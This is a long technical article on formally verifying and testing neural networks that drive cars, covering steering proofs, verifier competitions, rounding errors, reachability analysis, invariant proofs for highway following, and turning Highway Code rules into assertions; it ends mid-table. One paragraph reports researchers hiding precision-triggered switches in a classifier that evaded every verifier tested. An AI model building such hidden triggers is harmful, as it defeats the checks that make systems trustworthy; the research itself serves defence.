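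The team has not yet driven at those intermediate strengths, and they may not correspond to any real weather. In the standard formula, fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance, so if an object 20 metres away keeps half its contrast, one 80 metres away keeps a sixteenth. Fog half as dense would leave them with about 71% and 25% of their contrast. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves 75% and 53%, which makes distant objects far too visible. Blending day with night is even odder, because CARLA switches the headlights on at night and the blend combines their beams with daylight.

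### An average is not a lane

Ghalan's team attributes the urban failures in fog and low sun to the intermediate strengths. But the car left its lane on laps run at full strength, where the calculated deviation was well inside the limit, so the criterion was wrong at that strength in both conditions. Its verdict for the whole range was right only because the deviation exceeded the limit at some other strength.

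Averaging over the route is one likely reason. Suppose a network's steering error is five times the limit at three neighbouring positions and zero at the other 130. The average error is 15/133, or 11%, of the limit, so the network passes easily. But by the study's formula, an error five times the limit would move the car 3.3 metres sideways in 1.85 seconds, almost the width of the lane. Errors to the left on one stretch can also cancel errors to the right on another. The team used an average because judging each network by its worst single image rejected networks that drove cleanly, since a brief error that soon reverses does little harm. Limiting the average over each stretch of a few seconds would be stricter and fit the purpose better.

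The criterion also does not account for how well the network steers in clear weather. It measures only the deviation from that steering and allows the full 0.668 metres for it, although the largest urban network already strays 0.40 metres from the lane centre in clear conditions. In low sun, that network used the full allowance and still passed, while at night it stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre and failed.

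The team set T to 1.85 seconds by looking at the steering deviation at which highway laps began to leave the lane, so the perfect agreement on the highway partly results from that choice, as it did with the tuned models of the table-leg handover. The team reports that the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of T spanning a factor of 1.7. The urban verdicts seem more sensitive. The limit is proportional to 1/T², so lowering T to 1.65 seconds would raise it by about 26%. The worst combinations found for the largest network and the fog failure at strength 0.41 would then count as safe.

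Finally, the images come from fixed positions on the route. Once a steering error has moved the car away from those positions, the camera records images outside the verified set. The study proves a limit on average steering over a list of blended images, but it relies on simulated laps to conclude that the car stays in its lane. A proof of lane-keeping would have to model the network and the car's motion together, using reachable sets or an invariant.

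Even so, the method is useful for choosing tests. Within minutes it identified fog strengths that nobody had tried, and a simulator can render fog at many densities. The extra scrutiny of the urban road also seems justified. The team trained sixteen more networks for that road and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there.

### The size of network that a verifier can handle

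The annual verification competition gives a fair picture of what the tools can do. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which a small team built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

That success rate depends on which problems people submit. Each group of problems has to fit a time limit, typically about six hours, and some proposers shrink their networks before submitting them. The two vision transformers in the image-recognition problems have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. For the object-detection problems, the proposers replaced the main part of a well-known network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it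 appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change.

Even with more computing time, a verifier can leave some problems unsolved. One researcher trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of the problems timed out overall, and 14% did for one of the networks.

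Driving networks are mostly larger than the competition's networks. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a compact research network with 68 million parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA offers to developers for use inside cars. KrASIA's *China’s automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving* reports that the head of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto put the company's production in-car model at more than four billion parameters. That is about 29 times the size of the competition's largest network and more than 50,000 times the size of its image-recognition transformers.

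The difficulty of a proof also depends on how many inputs can vary. The competition includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and the steering study kept its problem manageable by varying each image in only one way. Another kind of check needs less computation and can handle larger networks. It calculates the most that the output can change for a given change in the input, and compares this with the gap between the network's top two answers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that researchers have applied such checks to models with billions of parameters. But these checks also concern small balls around an image, and so have the same limits as other proofs about such sets. No one appears to have published a proof about weather or traffic for a production end-to-end network.

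A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner had one such result, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, a rule that would also benefit safety cases.

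### The arithmetic in the car

Verifiers usually analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. A car's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1.

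Szász and colleagues used this effect to build hidden switches into a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a few neurons that react to the precision or the order of the calculation. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, got 0.11% right when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. They tested ten verifier set-ups, and all of them missed the precision switch and the best hidden of the order switches. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verifier would still have examined a different calculation from the one that runs after installation.

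These networks were sabotaged, so they are weak evidence of how often an honest developer would run into trouble. Murray also tested three image classifiers as trained, using a certifier whose code had been formally verified. He found no false certificates at the distances that people normally certify. He did find false certificates for pairs of almost identical images, but in 32-bit arithmetic these images differed by at most about two millionths, too little to matter. He then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled each other out. The digit classifier's accuracy hardly changed, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images now had a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the altered classifier of everyday objects and animals, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

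Rounding matters more at lower precision, which carmakers use to save time. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's pairs of images were thousands of times further apart, at distances of up to 0.009. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the Chinese carmaker XPENG fits its driving model onto an older in-car chip partly through mixed-precision computing and operator fusion. Mixed-precision computing uses shorter numbers for some of the work, and operator fusion merges successive operations into one. Both can change the rounding, so a proof about the trained network would not automatically apply to the version in the car.

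Rounding can also make a network violate a requirement that it meets in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. If a proof relies on the exact behavior to show that a car never brakes less when an obstacle is closer, its conclusion could be false for the program that runs in the car.

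The competition's organisers have had the same difficulty judging counterexamples. Since 2026 they have run each one on a fixed version of the software, and a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. They accept that any verdict on such borderline cases depends on the software and hardware.

A developer can reduce the problem by choosing one chip, software version and order of operations, and verifying exactly that calculation. Alternatively, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the output and requires that much extra margin in the proof. On most of his networks, this method lost few certificates and took milliseconds per image. However, his theory covers only fairly simple networks and excludes functions that introduce their own rounding errors, such as the exponentials in transformer layers like those in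 XPENG's image encoder.

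## Proofs about the network and the car together

Local bounds on single outputs cannot rule out a crash, because a crash depends on a whole sequence of outputs. An output that is harmless once may be dangerous if the network repeats it, or reverses it a second later. To include the car's motion in the proof, engineers can calculate step by step which states the car could reach, or find an invariant and prove that the controller never breaks it.

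### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks show how much the two kinds of proof can differ. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The networks give one of five pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks with a new verifier. They proved, for all 42 networks they tried, that the advice is never "no turn" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property failed for one network, which disagreed with the lookup table. One property took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on another four. By contrast, Ladner and colleagues report that each problem about the same networks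 in the 2026 verification competition had a time limit of about two minutes.

All ten properties concern a single run of a network. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that it sometimes does not, even in a model where the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

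Bak and Tran worked backwards from every state in which the two aircraft are dangerously close, which includes being within 500 feet horizontally. To avoid analysing the networks layer by layer, they rounded the state of the aircraft to a grid. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could run the networks on each relevant one. Whenever the rounded system led to a near collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks. They usually had a confirmed case within a minute.

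In one encounter, the networks advise a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes into range, but their own aircraft is too slow to get clear. This advice would satisfy a single-run property, but the aircraft still collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the other's path when the networks advise it to turn back. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

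Random simulation rarely found these cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When altitude changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower domain, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the rounded system, so a developer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions of the system.

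### Stepping a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as every position within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. A verifier bounds the network's output over that set, using bound propagation or a similar method. The equations of motion then give a set that contains every state the car could be in one time step later, and the calculation repeats from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the modelled car is safe throughout the period analysed.

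The sets are over-estimates, and the errors compound from step to step. Suppose a controller halves the car's distance x from the lane centre at every step, so that its correction is −x/2. If x starts within ±0.2 metres, it is within ±0.1 metres after one step. A tool that stores only the ranges of x and the correction loses the link between them, so it adds ±0.2 and ±0.1 and gets ±0.3. After four steps its range is just over ±1 metre, which breaks the 0.9-metre limit of the lane-keeping example, although the car is actually within 1.25 centimetres of the centre.

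The shape of the sets causes further losses of precision. Many tools store each set as a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The smallest such box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, and the next step has to start from the whole box. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the effect often made errors compound rapidly when researchers simply chained network bounds to a model of the motion.

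*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a tool, CLIPPER, that can avoid much of the loss in the lane example. It expresses later states as linear functions of the starting state, much as CROWN does with the layers of one network, which preserves the link between x and the correction. CLIPPER can also split a set at a later step instead of only at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems. CLIPPER still reports its sets as boxes, so wrapping still occurs when the motion rotates them.

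Other methods change the direction of the calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward steps from the starting states with backward steps from the unsafe ones. The backward steps are hard because the tool has to find which inputs could have produced a given output. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) calculates how close the system would come to failure from each state in the worst case. That worst case includes a bounded error in the measured state, which most of the proofs described here leave out.

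The result normally holds only up to the last step of the calculation, however tight the sets are. At ten steps a second, a 50-step proof covers five seconds of driving. A car that is safe for those five seconds may already be approaching a queue of traffic too fast to stop.

The guarantee holds for unlimited time if the set at one step lies entirely inside the set at the step before, because the car can then never leave that earlier set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. A set that the car can never leave is called an invariant, and it is also possible to search for one directly.

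### Proving an invariant

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. A formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α, which can contain control decisions, differential equations and loops that repeat any number of times. KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, by Enguerrand Prebet, Samuel Teuber and André Platzer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, introduces the idea with a toy car. The car is at position p and must keep p above zero. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and may choose any v that satisfies

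p + Tv > 0.

At any time t before the next decision, the position is p + tv. This lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so the position stays positive until the controller decides again. The same argument applies to every later decision, so p > 0 is an invariant and the proof holds for trips of any length.

The argument holds however the controller chooses v. To apply the proof to a network, a verifier has to show that for every positive p, the network outputs a v with p + Tv > 0. Like the ten properties of the aircraft networks, this condition concerns a single run of the network. Unlike them, it comes from a proof about the motion, so verifying it does imply safety.

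The invariant is hard to find. For a car following another car, it has to exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable, which requires a formula for stopping distances. The condition "the gap is greater than zero" is too weak, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second one metre behind a slower car satisfies it and is about to crash.

### A safe gap on the highway

Prebet's team worked on a highway problem that the ABZ 2025 conference set as a challenge. Their model has two cars on one straight lane. The car ahead may brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as its limits allow. The controlled car behind it observes the traffic at least every T seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals. The controlled car can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, while the car ahead may brake with a deceleration of up to B, which can be larger than b.

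The controlled car may choose an acceleration a only if it could keep it up for T seconds, then brake, and still stop behind the other car. If its speed is v, the other car's speed is w and both cars have length L, the distance between their positions has to exceed

L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)(aT²/2 + vT).

The second term is the controlled car's stopping distance, and the third subtracts the other car's. The last term is the extra distance that the controlled car needs because it may not start braking for T seconds. (A separate condition applies if the car would come to a halt within that time.)

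Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and T = 1 second. If the controlled car holds its speed until it brakes, the required distance is

L + 90 − 56.25 + 30 = L + 63.75 metres.

The positions refer to the same point on each car, so the clear road between the bumpers has to be more than 63.75 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving. More than half of that comes from the assumption that the car ahead brakes harder. If both cars braked at 8, 30 metres would be enough. The same formula gives the limits for other actions, here with an illustrative acceleration of 2 metres per second squared:

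| Clear road between the cars | What the controlled car may do |
|---|---|
| Less than 33.75 m | Nothing is safe: if the car ahead brakes fully, braking may not prevent a crash |
| 33.75 to 63.75 m | Brake |
| 63.75 to 77.15 m | Brake or hold speed |
| More than 77.15 m | Brake, hold speed or accelerate |

KeYmaera X checked the team's proofs in about three minutes in total. They show that a car whose controller follows these rules never hits the other car, however long the trip lasts, provided the trip does not start in the situation described in the first row of the table. A matching proof covers the case where the controlled car is in front.

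The networks in the study receive the positions and speeds of the cars and score three actions: brake, idle and accelerate. The car takes the action with the highest score. Braking always satisfies the condition, so the verifier has to prove that, in every state the invariant allows, idling or accelerating scores highest only if the gap is large enough for that action. The formula contains squared speeds, and most network verifiers handle only linear conditions, so the team used its own tool, NCubeV.

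### A brake that speeds the car up

Before checking a network, the team found that the simulator did not match the written specification, which defined "brake" as a deceleration. In the simulator's configuration, the command lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" reduced the target to 15, and the car accelerated. For the same reason, the command to go faster could slow the car down.

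The networks supplied with the challenge had learned to drive with these commands, so a proof based on the specification would not have applied to them. Prebet's team changed the configuration so that each action set the acceleration directly, then trained new networks.

Their first network drove 1,000 simulated trips without a crash. The second was much smaller, because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. The team also trained it on harder traffic, in which each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every control step. It had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a hard-braking car ahead, but both networks then failed verification.

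| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
| Cars in the requirement | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from them in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them when the car ahead braked hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

A counterexample region is a set of states in which the network chooses an action that the condition forbids. A forbidden action does not always cause a crash, because the car ahead may not brake, so the team ran simulations from a representative state in each region to look for actual crashes. The last two rows give counts from this search, not crash rates on typical trips. They also do not show that the second network was worse, since its requirement covered more cars and the team assumed different brakes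 for it.

The first network crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and it could have avoided every crash by braking. It had not learned to brake in time, probably because the simulator's traffic model, which was developed to study congestion, hardly ever makes a car stop suddenly. The network had also trained with full braking power, whereas the specification guarantees only a weaker minimum.

The simulator caused some of the second network's crashes. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking, the car crashed even when the team replaced the network's choice with an emergency stop, which is safe according to the proof. The simulator moves the cars in short time steps and treats their speed as constant during each step. With steps of a tenth of a second, this adds 1.5 metres to the 90 metres a car needs to stop from 30 metres per second. With shorter steps, the emergency-stop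 crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

### The sandbox and the shield

The condition on the network can also serve as a check while the car is driving. Prebet's team tried two such guards, a sandbox and a shield, on the first network. The sandbox replaces the network's chosen action with braking if that action breaks the condition. The shield removes the forbidden actions, then takes the highest-scoring action among the rest.

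The team ran 1,000 simulations for each version, all from starting states that the invariant allows. The figures for ordinary traffic come from the team's conference slides. The score is the simulator's reward for good driving.

| | Ordinary traffic: crashes | Ordinary traffic: score | Hard braking ahead: crashes | Hard braking ahead: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0% | 17.63 | 99.6% | 5.44 |
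| With sandbox | 0% | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 |
| With shield | 0% | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 |

The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car's brakes had only their guaranteed strength. The shield and the sandbox each prevented every crash. In ordinary traffic, the shield did not lower the driving score, while the sandbox lowered it slightly, probably because it always falls back on braking even when idling would be safe.

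These tests are less rigorous than the proof behind them. The sandbox ran as ordinary Python code, without the formally verified compilation the method can provide. The shield is supposed to act only while the traffic behaves as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states, so the team relaxed the rule. They also had to widen the range of permitted speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside its own limits.

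### What the tools could handle in 2026

People had to find the invariant for the highway proof. Reachability tools require less human insight and can handle more complicated motion, but their proofs cover only a limited time. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems. The table gives times for CLIPPER and CORA, the strongest of the other tools, on some of the problems where the requirement was true and the task was to prove it.

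| Problem | Quantities in the state | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Inconclusive |
| Unicycle (a simple steered vehicle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

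Cruise control in a straight line is now easy for CLIPPER. Steering is harder, even with fewer state variables, because turning rotates the sets and makes the boxes around them grow. CORA stores its sets in a more flexible shape and is faster on steering problems. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or docking problems. Akinwande and colleagues say that the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

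The comparison also replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, the same kind of approximation that caused the spurious crashes in the highway simulator. A proof of this kind covers only the stepped model, so someone still has to show that the real vehicle is safe between steps.

Developers can make verification easier by using a learned controller that divides the possible states into cells and takes one fixed action in each, as Kresse and colleagues did. A verifier can then look up the action instead of bounding it. When a proof fails, their method searches for earlier actions that would have avoided the danger, and changes only the affected cells.

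They applied this to five cruise-control controllers following a car at constant speed, a simpler problem than the highway model. After repair, all five passed for unlimited time from about 96% of the safe starting states within the tested range. Verification and repair took about 19 seconds per controller when the method had to compute which states no action could keep safe. When those states were supplied in advance, repair changed the controllers' actions in about 8% of cases, compared with about 97% when the same controllers were retrained until they passed. This supports the worry that retraining a network to fix one fault can alter its behaviour almost everywhere.

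In another test by Kresse and colleagues, a controller for a steered car had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The method repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. They could not say whether the violation was a rare real fault or a result of the over-estimate. More simulation of the same kind would have been slow to settle this, because the simulated car almost never entered several of the repaired cells.

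Other researchers are working on the step from the proved controller to the program in the car. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (2025) checks the code of driving controllers, including neural ones, against invariant sets. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) address the rounding problem for proofs over unlimited time.

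## Simulation with automatic rule checks

A simulator can run driving networks of any size, including those too large for today's verifiers. Judging the drives is harder than running them, and it is done with assertions. Many assertions come from driving codes, which were written for human drivers.

### From Rule 170 to a formula

The last clause of Rule 170, in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, tells British drivers at junctions to wait until there is "a gap large enough" for them to cross or join the other road safely. A learner driver soon learns to judge such a gap, but an engineer writing the rule as code has to decide what to measure.

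Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, separate the words about time, such as "until", from those about space, such as "safe gap". In the proposal by Schwammberger and colleagues, a safe gap for car E becomes

sg(E) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E,

which means that a stretch of road is free and that its length ℓ is at least the size E needs. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, leave that size open for the time being, because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. It also depends on the speed of the other traffic, which the formula does not contain. A vehicle 80 metres away takes six seconds to arrive at 30 mph and three seconds at 60 mph. If E needs five seconds to cross, the same 80 metres is enough in the first case and far too little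 in the second.

The words about time are also easy to get wrong. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, express the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. With shorter names, their formula is

□((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter)).

Here □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The formula means that whenever the car is watching while there is a gap and nobody is crossing, the gap stays open and nobody crosses until the car enters.

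That is different from Rule 170. If there is no gap, the part before the arrow is false, so the whole formula is true and does nothing to stop the car from pulling out. If a gap opens and closes again while the car patiently waits, the formula is false, although the car has done nothing wrong. A companion formula makes the car give way to road users who are crossing, but it does not mention gaps. A shorter formula comes closer to the rule:

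□(enter → gap).

Alves and his co-authors built a model and a small driving program using their formulas as a guide. They then verified 30 properties of the model and program, which do not necessarily share the formula's error. But if a developer copied the formula into an assertion checker, the checker would pass some dangerous drives and fail some good ones.

Rule 170 uses "should" for what drivers do, whereas Rule 171, on stop signs, uses "MUST" and cites the laws behind it. The engineer therefore has to decide whether a drive fails when the controller ignores a "should". Rules also change. An alteration to the Highway Code tells drivers to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross as well as those already crossing, but the 2021 formulas cover only people who are crossing.

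| Words in the Highway Code | What the engineer has to decide |
|---|---|
| A gap large enough to cross or join "safely" (Rule 170) | How long the car takes to clear the junction, and how much time to add as a margin |
| Pedestrians "waiting to cross" (Rule 170) | How close to the kerb a person has to stand, and facing which way |
| A signal "well before you turn left" (Rule 182) | How many seconds or metres count as "well before" |
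| A road "sufficiently clear ahead" for overtaking (Rule 162) | How fast an oncoming vehicle might be travelling |

German law raises the same problem. It says drivers must generally keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this into a formula by assuming a maximum braking strength for each vehicle, with a higher one for the vehicle ahead, as in the highway proof. These figures are not in the law, and a formula also has to drop the word "generally" or replace it with a list of exceptions.

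Language models can now do some of the translating. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4 and an older model to convert German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. This saves work, but someone still has to choose the numbers and check that the formula matches the rule.

### From formula to assertion

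An assertion about Rule 170 has to be checked at a particular moment, and a natural choice is the time step when the front of the car crosses the line at the end of the side road. Suppose the car needs 5 seconds to clear the junction and the engineer adds a margin of 2 seconds. The assertion then divides each approaching vehicle's distance by its speed and fails the drive if any result is below 7 seconds. A vehicle approaching at 30 mph therefore has to be at least 94 metres away.

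Schwammberger's team calls this moment the assertion reference point and uses it to distinguish four types of assertion. The examples in the table partly follow theirs for a left turn. The overtaking examples adapt Rule 163, which gives 1.5 metres as a guide when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph.

| Type | When the condition has to be true | Turning left at a junction | Overtaking a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
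| Invariant condition | At every time step of the recording | The car never touches another road user | The car is never within 1.5 m of the cyclist |
| Execution condition | At the reference point | No pedestrian is immediately in front as the car crosses the line | There is room ahead of the cyclist as the car moves out |
| Pre-condition | In the steps before it | The car was indicating at the turning sign and stayed behind any cyclist | The car signalled before it moved out |
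| Post-condition | In the steps after it | No vehicle on the main road had to brake hard | The car moved back to the left without cutting in |

The word "invariant" is weaker here than in a proof, because the assertion reports only that a condition was true throughout one recording.

The team's left-turn example has assertions about indicating, pedestrians and cyclists, but none for the clause about the gap. The team first coded the clauses that were easy to measure. It did not report checking any drives with these assertions.

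Engineers can translate a rule directly into an assertion when its text names something observable, such as an indicator. Otherwise they need a small physical model. For example, suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second overtakes a lorry travelling at 15, and has to gain 60 metres on it to move out, pass and return. That takes 6 seconds, in which the car covers 150 metres. An oncoming car at 25 metres per second covers another 150, so "sufficiently clear" means at least 300 metres of empty road. If the engineer assumes that oncoming cars may travel at 30 metres per second, the minimum rises to 330 metres.

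### Judging a network by its driving

Checking an assertion requires only a record of where the road users were, how fast they moved and which lights were on. The check is the same whether readable code or a network with four billion weights controlled the vehicle. The assertions still apply after the developer retrains the network, unlike a proof about the old weights.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) that testing is the only way to validate a complete driving system, because the system is too complex to model and its AI components are black boxes. The highway proofs suggest that this claim is too strong for small networks that receive positions and speeds, but it fairly describes end-to-end networks today.

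In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta judge simulation runs without relying on a model of the network. They use a rough model of the driving software to help generate scenarios, but they build the program that judges each run only from the requirement and a model of the surroundings. A mistake about the network can therefore produce a useless scenario, but not a wrong verdict.

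Assertions also test rules in combination. Two rules can conflict even when a developer has shown that the software obeys each one separately. Under Rule 163, drivers should wait behind a cyclist if they cannot leave enough space, and under Rule 169 they should not hold up a long queue. On a narrow road, a simulated car may fail one assertion or the other whatever it does. Alves and Schwammberger wanted to give rules different priorities in different situations but had not yet worked out how.

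### What a pass leaves open

The assertion "if there is a cyclist ahead, stay behind" also passes when there is no cyclist. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated left turns, a cyclist is present in only 40 of them, and the assertion passes in 990. The pass rate is 99%, but the car failed in 10 of the 40 runs in which the rule applied, or a quarter. In an extreme case from the handover study, simulation never triggered the assertion about hand speed.

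Goyal and colleagues deal with this by checking each run against the intended scenario as well as the requirement. They count a run that fits both as a relevant pass. If a run meets the requirement but doesn't fit the scenario, perhaps because the car that was supposed to cut in never did, they report that the traffic model may need revision. A developer could similarly count "not triggered" separately from "passed" for every assertion.

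Other dangerous conditions may never come up. If the car fails in one out of 10,000 versions of a junction, a test of 1,000 random versions has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. More runs make a miss less likely, but only within the range of conditions that the engineers chose to vary. If the test plan leaves out low sun, for example, the results won't show how the car handles it, however many junctions the plan includes.

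A drive can also be bad without breaking any rule on the list. In a track test described below, a car repeatedly edged forward while a pedestrian stood hesitating in front of it. An assertion about distance would not fail until the car was almost touching the person. A human examiner would have stopped the drive much earlier, for a reason few people would think to write down as a rule.

### Choosing which drives to simulate

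Engineers often describe a family of tests with a scenario program. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic, a programming language built for this. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. Each test case is one combination of three numbers: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

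The main assertion required more than 2.5 metres between car and pedestrian at every moment. Instead of a bare pass or fail, the software recorded a score:

ρ = (smallest distance during the drive) − 2.5 metres.

A negative score is a failure, and a score just above zero is a near miss. The threshold was a compromise because the simulator measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but 0.95 metres from its side. A pedestrian at the threshold is therefore about 40 centimetres from the car when in front of it, but about a metre and a half away when beside it.

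Fremont's team drew 1,294 test cases at random, and about 2% of them failed. Most failures were in one cluster, with others scattered among the cases where the pedestrian set off late. A few hand-picked tests would not have revealed this pattern. The software can also use the scores to guide the search, for instance by making small changes to the drives that came closest to failing.

Li and colleagues calculate the hardest cases for each type of road situation, such as joining or crossing another road. They use the vehicles' braking and acceleration to find starting positions from which a safe response is only just possible. Any failure from such a position was avoidable, so it cannot be blamed on the scenario. The method exposed accidents, software failures and broken traffic rules in four open-source driving systems, and Li's team says these would have been hard to find with random simulation.

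Their method also requires fewer tests, because a system that passes the hardest case should pass the easier ones. This holds only if the system performs no worse in easier cases than in the hardest one, which may not be true of neural controllers. One of the steering networks tested in fog and low sun deviated more at intermediate strengths than at full strength, so a developer would still have to test a network on the easier cases.

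Searching for failures has a side effect: the share of failed runs no longer estimates how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each run a weight. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) × Σ f(x) p(x)/q(x),

where f(x) is 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 otherwise.

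Suppose pedestrians hesitate for a long time in 1% of real crossings, and the developer raises that share to 50% in the tests. Each run with a long hesitation gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them with long hesitations, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or one failure in 1,000 crossings. Ordinary random testing would have produced about one failure in the same number of runs, too few for a useful estimate.

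The estimate is only as accurate as the measurement of p(x), the frequency of each situation on real roads. It is also sensitive to unexpected failures. Each run with a short hesitation has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure among them would almost triple the estimate.

### Simulation against a test track

Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of their simulated cases at GoMentum Station, a California test site they had modelled in detail for the simulator. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that was more than a year old at the time. Apollo uses neural networks to detect obstacles, but it is modular, so the results are not direct evidence about end-to-end networks. The pedestrian was a dummy on a motorized platform. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

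| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs that broke the 2.5 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
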